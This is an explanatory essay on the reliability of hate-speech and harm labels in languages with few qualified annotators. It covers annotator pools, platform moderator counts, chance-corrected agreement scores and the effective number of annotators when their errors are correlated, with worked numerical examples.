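# How reliable are harm labels in languages with few qualified annotators?

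## What is a harm label, and why can so few people give one in some languages?

A harm label is a recorded judgment that a text is harmful, or harmful in a particular way, such as being hateful, abusive, dangerous or unsafe. People make thousands of these judgments by reading social-media posts or chatbot answers and choosing a category from a short list. Platforms use the labels to train hate-speech filters. AI developers use them to test whether a model will produce or tolerate abuse, and whether a language model can assign the labels itself.

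Relying on a harm label assumes that somebody competent read the text. A project can find plenty of such people for English, but it may find only a few for Twi, Tigrinya or Maltese, and those few may well share a university, an employer or an activist network. The people who label texts in one language for one project are its annotator pool. How much to trust labels from a very small pool depends on how people produce labels and what they have to know to give good ones.

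### From a post to a gold label

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how its team collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers sort them into hate, abuse and neutral. One of the 15 is Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria. Suppose a Hausa post sent from Lagos, in the south, calls a man *aboki*.

A post has to be collected before it can be labelled. Twitter's search interface did not support Hausa, so Muhammad and colleagues searched by location, hashtag, user handle and keyword, with 36 keywords for hate and 149 for abuse. A trial round of labelling then showed that most of the Hausa tweets were harmless. The team illustrates why with the word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it returns many harmless posts. To get enough abusive posts, the team had annotators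 first go through separate batches and pick out posts that looked hateful or abusive.

The guidelines are the written instructions that define each category. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, adopts a distinction from Röttger and colleagues. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one fixed view of what counts as hate, ideally with worked examples for the hard cases. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own opinion, and the project treats their differences as information. A content-moderation team generally wants prescriptive guidelines. It might rule that *aboki* counts as hate whenever the writer uses it to belittle northerners. A descriptive project would ask each annotator whether a post containing the word seems hateful to them.

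The annotators then vote, ideally without knowing what the others chose. In AfriHate they could label a post hate, abusive or neutral, or flag it as being in the wrong language. If they chose hate, they also recorded the target as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. The majority vote became the gold label, meaning the post's final label. For Hausa, the label from the first pass counted as a fourth vote alongside the usual three. The Hausa pool had only three annotators, so the fourth vote may have come from someone who also cast one of the other three.

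Majority voting can end in a tie, as when four votes split two and two or three annotators choose three different categories. Many projects then use adjudication, in which a more experienced annotator decides the label or the annotators discuss it until they agree. A large pool can supply an adjudicator who has not yet voted, but a pool of three cannot, because all three have already voted.

Some projects keep more than the winning label. Bhandari describes how Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, trains on the share of annotators who found a text toxic. A text that three out of ten found toxic is labeled 0.3. Muhammad and colleagues published each annotator's labels alongside the gold ones so that others can see where annotators disagreed.

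Platforms use labels mostly as training data. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how reviewers mark the policy that a post breaks, and how the company uses those decisions to train the software that removes similar posts without a reviewer. X trains its abuse model on past violations it detected. Before X launches an automated rule, reviewers individually check a sample of the rule's decisions. People therefore both label the training data and check the automated decisions. If the same few people do both, the classifier learns the mistakes they share, and their checks don't catch them.

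Tests of AI models have the same weakness. On Hausa, the best model that Muhammad and colleagues trained on the project's own labels scored about 83 out of 100 against the gold labels. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored about 58 with 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The score is macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses in each category and averages the categories. Some of the gap is presumably skill, but some may arise because the first model had learned the habits of the same three people who labelled the test. Researchers who check a model judge, a language model that gives harm labels in place of a person, face the same problem, because they compare its answers with human labels and count every difference as the model's error.

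### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same texts would get the same labels if people labelled them again. Validity is how well the labels record the harm the project set out to record.

A made-up case shows how labels can be reliable and still wrong. Take 100 posts from Lagos that contain *aboki*, 40 of which use it as an insult. Three annotators from Kano, the largest city in the north, know the word only as "friend" and label all 100 posts neutral. They would give the same labels next month, and so would three of their neighbours. The labels are therefore highly reliable, but they miss all 40 insults, and a classifier trained on them will learn that the word is harmless. The agreement score doesn't reveal the error because all three annotators share it. Three annotators from Lagos would spot it at once, but they would be a different pool.

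Real labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Bhandari cites a finding by Maronikolakis and colleagues that tweets in African American English are disproportionately labelled "hateful". A plausible reason is that annotators who don't use a dialect mistake its ordinary forms for aggression. If most of them make the same mistake, repeating the labelling will only confirm the wrong label.

### What "qualified" requires

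A qualified annotator knows the language, the writer's variety of it and the social setting well enough to tell what the writer is doing with a text. Fluency is the easiest of these requirements to meet. The annotators from Kano are native speakers, but they are not qualified to label posts from Lagos. Somebody from Lagos might do just as badly on posts from Kano, by mistaking talk between friends for insults.

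Reading can also be an obstacle. The Moroccan Arabic tweets in AfriHate come in both Arabic and Latin letters, so a person who speaks the language at home but reads only one of the two alphabets could label only some of them. Amharic and Tigrinya have a script of their own. Writers also mix languages within a post. Existing language-identification software often does so badly on African social-media text that Muhammad and colleagues built their own tool, and they still asked annotators to flag posts in other languages that it had missed.

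Slang changes quickly and varies between social circles. The AfriHate team first asked native speakers for hateful and abusive words, then turned to social-media influencers, whose followers sent in more words through an anonymous form. The followers came from more varied backgrounds, so the vocabulary became broader. This suggests that a handful of native speakers, however good, will not know all the current insults.

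The hardest requirement is knowledge of local politics and groups. One published Somali example asks a person from the Jareer community how they dare support a move by someone called Hassan. In English it reads like a political quarrel. The gold label is hate based on ethnicity, which makes sense to a reader who knows that the Jareer are a minority that has long faced discrimination. A Zulu example warns dark-skinned people who like "foreigner movies" to stay away from eThekwini, the municipality around Durban. "Foreigner" here translates a derogatory Zulu term for African migrants, and Durban has seen deadly attacks on such migrants. A reader who knew neither fact would take the warning for travel advice and miss the threat.

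Translation does not reliably make up for a shortage of qualified annotators. In the survey reported in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native Mandarin speakers.

Each person is therefore qualified to judge only some texts in a language, those from certain places and about certain conflicts. Far fewer people can judge a given post than can read it.

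### Counting the people

Nobody keeps a register of qualified annotators. The nearest public figures are counts of content moderators, who make the same kind of judgments and whose decisions can become training labels, as they do at Meta. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish these counts. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes the relevant article, which requires platforms to break the counts down by "each applicable official language of the Member States" and to report the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise.

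The figures below come from Meta for the first half of 2025 and from X for an April-to-September period before the EU's common reporting format took effect.

| Language | Facebook and Instagram, reviewers | X, primary language | X, secondary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 69 | 71 |
| Italian | 343 | 1 | 2 |
| Bulgarian | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Latvian | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Estonian | 3 | 0 | 0 |
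| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

TikTok also had few moderators for some languages. Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024 it had six for Estonian, eight for Croatian who also handled Serbian, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok still said it covered at least one official language of every EU member state. That can be true without any Maltese or Irish speakers, because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland.

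Companies define language expertise differently. X counts people with "professional proficiency" and warns that its primary and secondary columns overlap, so they cannot be added together. Meta counts reviewers who work on EU content in a given language. It leaves out about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who handle material, such as nudity, that can be reviewed without knowing the language. Its Spanish and Portuguese teams, which make up about two thirds of the people in its table, also cover the rest of the world. Neither company breaks its counts down by dialect or knowledge of local politics. Both are therefore counting fluent people, an unknown fraction of whom are qualified.

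Small languages have fewer users, but that explains only part of the difference in reviewer numbers. By Meta's figures for Facebook users, there was one German-language reviewer for roughly 58,000 users in Germany and Austria, and one Latvian-language reviewer for roughly 370,000 users in Latvia. The comparison is crude because the reviewers also cover Instagram and many people in Latvia post in Russian.

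For labelling, however, the absolute number of reviewers matters more than the ratio. Even if one reviewer were a fair share for Malta, there would be no second opinion to compare with theirs, and whatever they misread would go into the training data unchallenged. Meta also publishes, by language, the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later reversed. For Maltese it was 24.7%, the highest of any language, and for Irish 6.3%, among the lowest. The low Irish figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because the list includes no Irish-language reviewer and there may have been nobody able to notice the mistakes.

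All of these counts need some caution. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the first reports in the EU's common format and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they examined. YouTube, for instance, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Their main analyses did not cover staffing, but some staffing figures are also inconsistent. X reports a moderation team of 1,275 people, but its breakdown of the same team by years in the job adds up to 1,329.

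Platforms have since filed newer reports, in February and August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 showed 64 more human moderators in the EU than before, Social Media Today found. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 within months as it moved work to AI systems, according to Shopifreaks' *Instagram reaches 297 million EU users against Facebook's 264 million* (2026). These figures combine all languages, so they don't show which languages gained or lost moderators.

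Such figures are missing for languages other than the EU's official ones. Platforms have no duty to publish a breakdown for Amharic, Oromo or Burmese, although they have many users in all three. Meta states that its reviewers work in over 80 languages, while Africa alone has more than 2,000. It also states that additional reviewers handle EU content in languages other than the 24 official ones, but gives no numbers for them. The Maltese and Estonian figures are low even though both languages have the support of a state and a regulator.

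### Why there are so few

A shortage of speakers is seldom the main reason a language has few annotators. X lists one moderator with Italian as a primary language while Meta has 343, a gap that a shortage of Italian speakers cannot explain. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator numbers with the volume of posts in each language. The Media Leader reported that, according to the study, X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than English, so companies can staff smaller languages when they choose to.

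Companies often see little reason to invest in moderation for these languages. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* attributes the neglect of African countries in part to their status as marginal markets, with too little money going to both human moderators and AI systems. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes the same problem across the Global South: companies concentrate moderation on English-speaking users in the West, although their largest and fastest-growing user base is elsewhere. Part of the reason is that each new language needs its own recruitment, training and quality control, whether it brings in a hundred million users or half a million.

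Researchers have a different problem because they usually hire through crowd platforms, which are websites where people do small tasks for pay. Muhammad and colleagues found that two common platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, had no annotators available for African languages, although researchers have recruited Amharic annotators on another platform, Toloka. Muhammad and colleagues instead trained native speakers themselves and appointed a lead for each language to control quality. The resulting pools had 3 to 11 members. Organisers who recruit this way tend to go through people they can reach, which may be why members of small pools end up socially close.

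A platform that cannot send money to a country's banks or mobile wallets will have few workers there, even if people can sign up and whatever languages they speak. It is unclear how much of the shortage this explains. The level of pay probably matters too. The AfriHate annotators earned more than the minimum wage, but someone who reads two scripts, follows regional politics and knows current insults may well have better offers, and a research grant pays for a few months of their time at most.

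The work itself also drives people away. Annotators read abuse for hours, and people often learn to judge an insult well by belonging to the group it targets. Large platforms offer their moderators counselling and wellness sessions. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledged the toll on annotators' well-being and let them quit at any time. Seven of their fifteen languages had three annotators each, so one resignation would have removed a third of the people able to vote.

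## What do agreement scores measure when there are only two or three annotators?

People who use a Tigrinya or Maltese dataset often cannot read its texts, so they judge the labels by the inter-annotator agreement that the project reports. This is how often annotators gave the same text the same label, or how much more often they did so than chance would predict. Agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity. With two or three annotators, it is weak evidence even of reliability, partly because it compares so few people and because researchers calculate it in several incompatible ways.

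### Six scores for the same 100 posts

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators gave the same label. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement scores, that it can overstate reliability when one category is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators who label nearly every text harmless will agree on nearly every text, even if they chose the labels without reading.

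The other common scores subtract the agreement that chance would produce. As Klein sets out, they share one form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less than chance. The scores differ mainly in how they set $P_e$, which nobody can observe. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that $P_e$ follows from an assumption about how annotators would assign labels if the agreement being measured were absent.

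*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a project in Myanmar in which annotators worked in pairs, both labelling the same posts. Suppose a batch of 100 posts contains one hateful post. If one annotator finds it and the other labels all 100 as not hate, they agree on 99 posts but disagree on the only hateful one.

Cohen's κ (kappa), which is for two annotators, calculates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Suppose one annotator marks 1% of posts as hate and the other marks none. If they labelled at these rates regardless of content, they would agree on "hate" 0.01 × 0 = 0% of the time and on "not hate" 0.99 × 1 = 99% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 99%, the same as observed agreement, so κ is 0. κ is also 0 in every other case where one annotator uses a single label throughout and the other does not. *Move Fast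 and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, reports a κ of 0.000 in such cases.

Fleiss' κ works for any number of annotators and pools their labels. One of the 200 labels here is "hate", so the pooled rate $p$ is 0.005. Chance agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.99005$. This is slightly higher than the observed agreement, so the score is just below zero.

Krippendorff's α (alpha) also pools the labels but uses disagreement instead of agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the formula in *RedactionBench* (2026), expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the 200, without putting the first one back, will differ. That chance is 0.01, the same as the observed disagreement, so α is 0. Researchers like α because it still works when some annotators skipped some texts.

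Randolph's free-marginal κ ignores how often annotators used each label and sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, which is 0.5 for a choice between hate and not hate. Gwet's AC1 does take label frequency into account. With two categories, it sets chance agreement at $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one label's share of all the annotators' labels pooled together. This value is small when one label is rare.

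| Score | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | no correction | 0.99 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fleiss' κ | 0.99005 | −0.005 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.99 | 0 |
| Randolph's free-marginal κ | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.00995 | 0.99 |

So the same 200 labels look worthless or nearly perfect, depending on the formula. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts statisticians' dispute over which impression is right. Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, objects that κ's chance term treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to show high reliability when the items are nearly all alike.

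Kraemer's side has the better case on the 100 posts. Only one post gave any evidence of whether both annotators could recognise hate, and they disagreed on it. If the second annotator had also marked that post as hate, κ would have been 1 instead of 0. Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting agreement on each label separately, which here would show that 198 of the 199 "not hate" labels had a match but the only "hate" label did not.

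AC1 and free-marginal κ can also be high when annotators don't read the posts. If two people each mark a random 1% of posts as hate without reading any, they will agree on about 98% of posts, with an AC1 of about 0.98 and a free-marginal κ of about 0.96. Cohen's κ will be about 0, which is correct because they agree only by chance.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend using AC1 in every case. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, and κ was very low on questions where one answer was much more common than the others. On one of those questions, according to the paper, the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common trial designs and tended to choose the most common, "parallel". AC1 was still 0.78, against a κ of 0.23. This is a reason for caution, because annotators who all miss the same insult can also get a high AC1.

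### Comparing one language with another

Even when agreement scores are calculated with the same formula, comparing them can mislead if hate is more common in one language's dataset than in another's. Suppose two annotators each recognise 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. They label one set in which half the posts are hateful and another in which 5% are.

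| Prevalence of hate | Percentage agreement | Cohen's κ | Free-marginal κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The annotators are equally good in both rows, but when hate becomes rare, κ falls by almost half and AC1 rises by almost half. A project that collects posts by searching for insults therefore tends to get a higher κ than one that samples at random, even with the same annotators.

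Real studies show the same pattern. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people relabeled texts from published studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and α was below 0.45 even though annotators agreed more than 85% of the time. According to the paper, changing one label in a set with so few positives can shift α greatly if the set has only 100 texts.

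Agreement scores are even harder to compare when they are calculated with different formulas. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied both formulas to the same diagnoses of personality disorders, and for one pair of clinicians κ was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. If those scores had been published for two different languages, a reader might have concluded that the language with the higher score had better annotators.

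Hate-speech researchers report agreement using different coefficients, so their scores can't be compared directly. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) lists the agreement reported for four existing datasets used to train its models. One English dataset had a Cohen's κ of 0.84 and another a Krippendorff's α of 0.46, while a Malay dataset had a Fleiss' κ of 0.85 and a Mandarin one 0.82. These scores don't show that the Malay labels are far more reliable than those in the second English dataset, because the English annotators had to separate hateful from merely offensive posts, while the Malay dataset had only two categories. In the Mandarin project, software labelled the texts first and people corrected the labels, so annotators may have agreed partly because they saw the same suggestion.

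Scores from different formulas therefore cannot be compared across languages, and scores from the same formula can be compared only if the categories, their prevalence and the annotation process are similar. Projects that publish each annotator's labels (disaggregated labels) avoid part of the problem, because anyone can then calculate all six scores and see how often each person used each label.

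### Two votes or three

With two annotators, every disagreement is a tie. *SGHateCheck* shows the problem this causes. It is a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors in four languages of Singapore: Singlish (the local colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. Ng and colleagues wrote each sentence to be either clearly hateful or clearly not hateful, then asked native speakers to confirm this. Three people labelled each sentence in Singlish, Malay and Mandarin, but only two labelled each sentence in Tamil.

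| Language | Labels per sentence | Sentences | Not unanimous | No majority | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 3 | 2,974 | 279 | 3 | 0.800 |
| Malay | 3 | 2,253 | 212 | 5 | 0.817 |
| Mandarin | 3 | 2,848 | 518 | 7 | 0.682 |
| Tamil | 2 | 2,851 | 292 | 292 | 0.672 |

Annotators disagreed on 10% of the Tamil sentences and 18% of the Mandarin ones. A third vote settled almost all the Mandarin disagreements, but the project had to discard all 292 disputed Tamil sentences. These were presumably among the harder sentences, so discarding them probably made the Tamil test easier.

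Tamil has the lowest α, but in the raw votes an average pair of annotators agreed more often on Tamil sentences (about 90%) than on Mandarin ones (about 88%). The Tamil α cannot cover only the sentences left after exclusions, although Ng and colleagues describe the α values that way. Both annotators agreed on every Tamil sentence that was left, which would make α exactly 1.

A third annotator breaks ties but does not add much information about how people in general would label the texts. For each of the 511 Mandarin sentences on which two out of three annotators agreed, changing one person's vote could have changed the outcome. Three annotators also form only three pairs, so one who labels unusually can lower the overall score by reducing agreement in two of them.

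A single annotator seems to have lowered the agreement score in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026). Three experienced annotators reached an AC1 of 0.62 on whether posts contained stigma. In the next round, with one newcomer and two returning annotators, AC1 fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer's AC1 with each of them was about 0.1. Readers cannot tell from the overall score alone whether all three were confused or one saw the task differently, or which of them was right.

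Percentage agreement also becomes ambiguous with three people, because it can mean how often all three agree or how often the average pair does. On one question, Zec and colleagues report 84%, which matches the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed. The average pair agreed on about 89%. With only two categories, at least two of any three people must choose the same one, so average pairwise agreement cannot fall below a third.

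### Uncertainty about texts and about people

James recommends a confidence interval for every agreement score, so that readers can see how precise the score is. Researchers often calculate this interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of texts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After doing this perhaps a thousand times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

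When intervals are computed by resampling texts, the annotators stay the same in every draw. The intervals therefore estimate how the score would vary with other texts. They don't estimate how it would vary with other annotators, which is usually what someone with a three-person pool needs to know. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which resampled 200 medical questions, is unusually clear in stating that its intervals were conditional on the physicians who took part.

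The bootstrap can also fail when one label is rare, as *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) found for some of its agreement scores. With the 100 posts, about 37% of random draws will leave out the single disputed post. Both annotators then have only "not hate" labels, and Cohen's κ is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero. In every other draw, κ is 0. If the software drops the undefined results, the interval will run from 0 to 0, which looks like complete certainty.

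Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, measured how much an agreement score depends on which raters are chosen. Nine psychologists had sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development, with an AC1 agreement score of 0.63. When Gwet left out two psychologists at a time, the score ranged from 0.59 to 0.72. The 95% interval ran from about 0.54 to 0.72 when it allowed only for the choice of images. Allowing for the choice of psychologists as well widened it to 0.48 to 0.78, which means that the choice of psychologists contributed more uncertainty than the choice of images.

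With a panel of nine, the standard error due to the raters was 5.5 percentage points. For a panel of three drawn from equally varied psychologists, Gwet's formula would put it at nearly 10. This is an extrapolation, because Gwet's simulations tested the method with panels of 5 to 13.

A bootstrap over raters resamples people instead of texts. With annotators A, B and C, the researcher repeatedly draws three names at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from those people's labels. Of the 27 equally likely draws, six contain all three people, 18 contain one person twice (such as A, A and B), and three contain the same person three times. A person always agrees with a copy of themselves, so the repeats inflate agreement unless the researcher excludes those pairs. After excluding them, the researcher has only different combinations of the three original pairs. With two annotators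 there is only one pair, so resampling cannot show any variation.

The result also depends on how annotators are resampled. *LongEval* (2023), which concerns human ratings of summaries, draws annotators afresh for each text, so one annotator's consistent strictness is spread over all the draws and largely averages out. Drawing annotators once for the entire dataset keeps that strictness visible. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) uses a related method to determine how many raters a task needs. It calculates agreement repeatedly with three raters per item, then four, then five, until adding more makes no significant difference. But a project has to recruit more than three raters before it can learn whether three would have been enough.

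With three annotators, the most useful thing to publish may be the agreement score for each pair. If the scores are 0.75, 0.30 and 0.28, readers can see that one annotator differs from the other two, but they still won't know how a fourth would have labelled the texts.

### The reliability of an average

All the scores so far describe how closely individual annotators match. Most projects combine their labels, however, and combined labels are usually more reliable than individual ones. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that projects should report both figures. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

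$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The formula follows from treating each rating as a signal that all raters pick up plus an error of the rater's own. The signal accounts for a share $r$ of the variation in ratings, and error accounts for the remaining $1 - r$. Averaging $k$ ratings doesn't change the signal's variation but divides the error's variation by $k$, because independent errors partly cancel. The signal's share of the variation in the average is therefore $r / (r + (1-r)/k)$, which rearranges to the formula.

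If one rater has a reliability of 0.34, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.61 (1.02 / 1.68). Reaching 0.80 would take eight raters, more than many small languages have.

Wong and Paritosh checked the formula on 353 pairs of words that 13 people had rated for similarity. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair from new raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Between the two sets, α was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula predicted this increase closely from only two ratings per pair.

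Small pools of harm annotators depart from these conditions in two ways. Most projects produce a gold label by majority vote on yes-or-no labels, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for such votes. The formula also assumes that annotators make independent errors, but colleagues and friends can easily make the same ones. If three people misread an insult in the same way, averaging their labels will not cancel the mistake. Their agreement will raise $r$, because the formula counts whatever annotators have in common as signal.

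The direct test is to have a second group label the same texts and compare the two sets of combined labels. This is feasible for English word pairs, but a language with only three qualified annotators has no second group.

### Cut-offs for acceptable agreement

Readers commonly interpret κ using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. For Krippendorff's α, many projects treat 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* gives about 0.33 as its example of a low score. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), hate-speech researchers have not settled on a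 threshold, and many report no agreement score.

These cut-offs give inconsistent results for the examples above. Agreement between the two imaginary annotators who recognised 80% of hateful posts was "moderate" by κ when half the posts were hateful, but only "fair" when 5% were. By AC1, it was "almost perfect" on the second set. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, though people do. The category also depends on whether reliability is measured for one rater or for an average of several. A reliability of 0.34 for one rater is "fair", while the 0.61 for an average of three is "substantial", even though the raters read no more carefully. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to combined ratings.

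In *SGHateCheck*, Ng and colleagues call agreement acceptable in all four languages because each α exceeds 0.667, but Tamil's exceeds it by only 0.005. A rough calculation from the number of sentences that annotators disagreed on suggests a margin of error of about ±0.03, before allowing for the choice of annotators. The true margin is wider because many of the sentences are copies of one template with a different group's name inserted. Tamil's agreement could therefore be slightly above or slightly below the cut-off. A cut-off can still be a useful prompt to reread the guidelines, but it is a poor basis for accepting one language's labels and rejecting another's.

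### Agreement with oneself

Self-agreement is the rate at which a person gives a text the same label when they see it again. Researchers can calculate it as a percentage or correct it for chance with the formulas above, treating the person's two rounds as two annotators. They can measure it even in a language with only one annotator, and they can use it to check how consistently someone judges texts in a second language. The second round should come long enough after the first for the person to have forgotten most of their answers.

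How well annotators agree with their own earlier labels (self-agreement) helps explain why they disagree with each other. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), two people sorted news articles by topic, and the α between them was 0.728. The first person's α with their own earlier labels was 0.796. Most of the gap between the two people and perfect agreement may therefore come from inconsistent labeling when categories are unclear, and only a small part from lasting differences of opinion. If self-agreement had been 0.98, lasting differences would be the more likely cause. Inconsistent labeling calls for clearer guidelines, while lasting differences may call for more annotators or for keeping both labels.

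The distinction is particularly useful for hate speech, where competent people can reasonably disagree but should seldom contradict themselves. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommended self-consistency checks for this reason, and its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech project that had used them. A low self-consistency score is a clear warning of a problem with the annotator or the guidelines, but a high score is less informative because people can repeat a mistake consistently, as the Kano annotators did with *aboki*.

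## How many independent judgments does a close-knit pool supply?

Combining several people's labels corrects one person's mistake only if the others don't make it too. The three imaginary annotators from Kano all misread *aboki*, so on those posts their three votes contained no more information than one. This is a shared error, a mistake that several annotators make because they have the same background, relied on the same source of information or took part in the same discussion.

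The effective number of annotators measures how much information a pool loses because its annotators' judgments are correlated. It is the number of independent annotators who would give as much information as the pool does.

### Deriving the effective number

Suppose $n$ annotators rate how harmful a text is. Each rating has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two annotators have correlation $r$. If $r$ is 0, knowing one annotator's error doesn't help predict another's, and if $r$ is 1, they all make the same errors.

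The variance of the average error comes from $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

With $m$ independent annotators, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r$ = 0.5, three annotators count as 3/2 = 1.5 independent ones, and ten count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$, so no number of such annotators counts as more than two independent ones.

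| Correlation of errors | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators | 20 annotators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of $n$ annotators have a pairwise correlation of $r$, their average rating is about as precise as that of $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent annotators. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes ten annotators equivalent to about five independent ones. The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator, but its $r$ is the correlation between ratings, not errors.

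The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), in which Clemen and Winkler studied a decision-maker consulting several experts with correlated errors. They described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list the usual causes of correlation between experts: they have similar training, see the same information and discuss their views. They cite an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales, and correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sports forecasting. Two good forecasters will agree partly because both are often right, so these correlations between judgments can't be used directly in the formula, where $r$ is the correlation between errors.

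In their own model, each judgment is a weighted sum of cues plus random noise. For a harm label, the cues might be a slur, the writer's username and a recent clash between two groups. Judgments correlate more when the cues tend to occur together and when judges weigh them alike. Carelessness lowers the correlation, so a low correlation isn't necessarily good.

Supervision can create correlation too. *Max-MIG* (2019) gives the example of junior annotators who make highly correlated mistakes because the same senior colleague advised them. A language lead who trains every annotator and answers all their questions could have the same effect.

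### Agreement can rise while the labels get worse

Suppose three annotators label 1,000 posts as hate or not hate, and each is wrong on 20% of them.

If three annotators each label 80% of posts correctly and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of posts, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The majority label is wrong on 10.4% of posts, because exactly two annotators err on 9.6% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three err on 0.8% (0.2³).

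Now suppose that on half the posts the three give one shared judgment, perhaps because they discuss those posts in a group chat before voting. The shared judgment is also wrong 20% of the time, so each annotator is as accurate as before. They still judge the other half independently. Overall agreement is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 68% = 84%, and the majority is wrong on 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of posts.

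| Per 1,000 posts | Independent errors | One shared judgment on half the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each annotator | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 84% |
| Wrong gold labels | 104 | 152 |
| Wrong gold labels with a unanimous vote | 8 | 104 |

Agreement has risen by 16 percentage points, while wrong gold labels have increased by almost half. If half the posts are hateful and annotators err equally in both directions, Cohen's κ rises from 0.36 to 0.68, or from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

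Two annotators are now both wrong on 12% of posts instead of 4%. The correlation between their errors is therefore (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, and the three annotators count as 1.5 independent ones.

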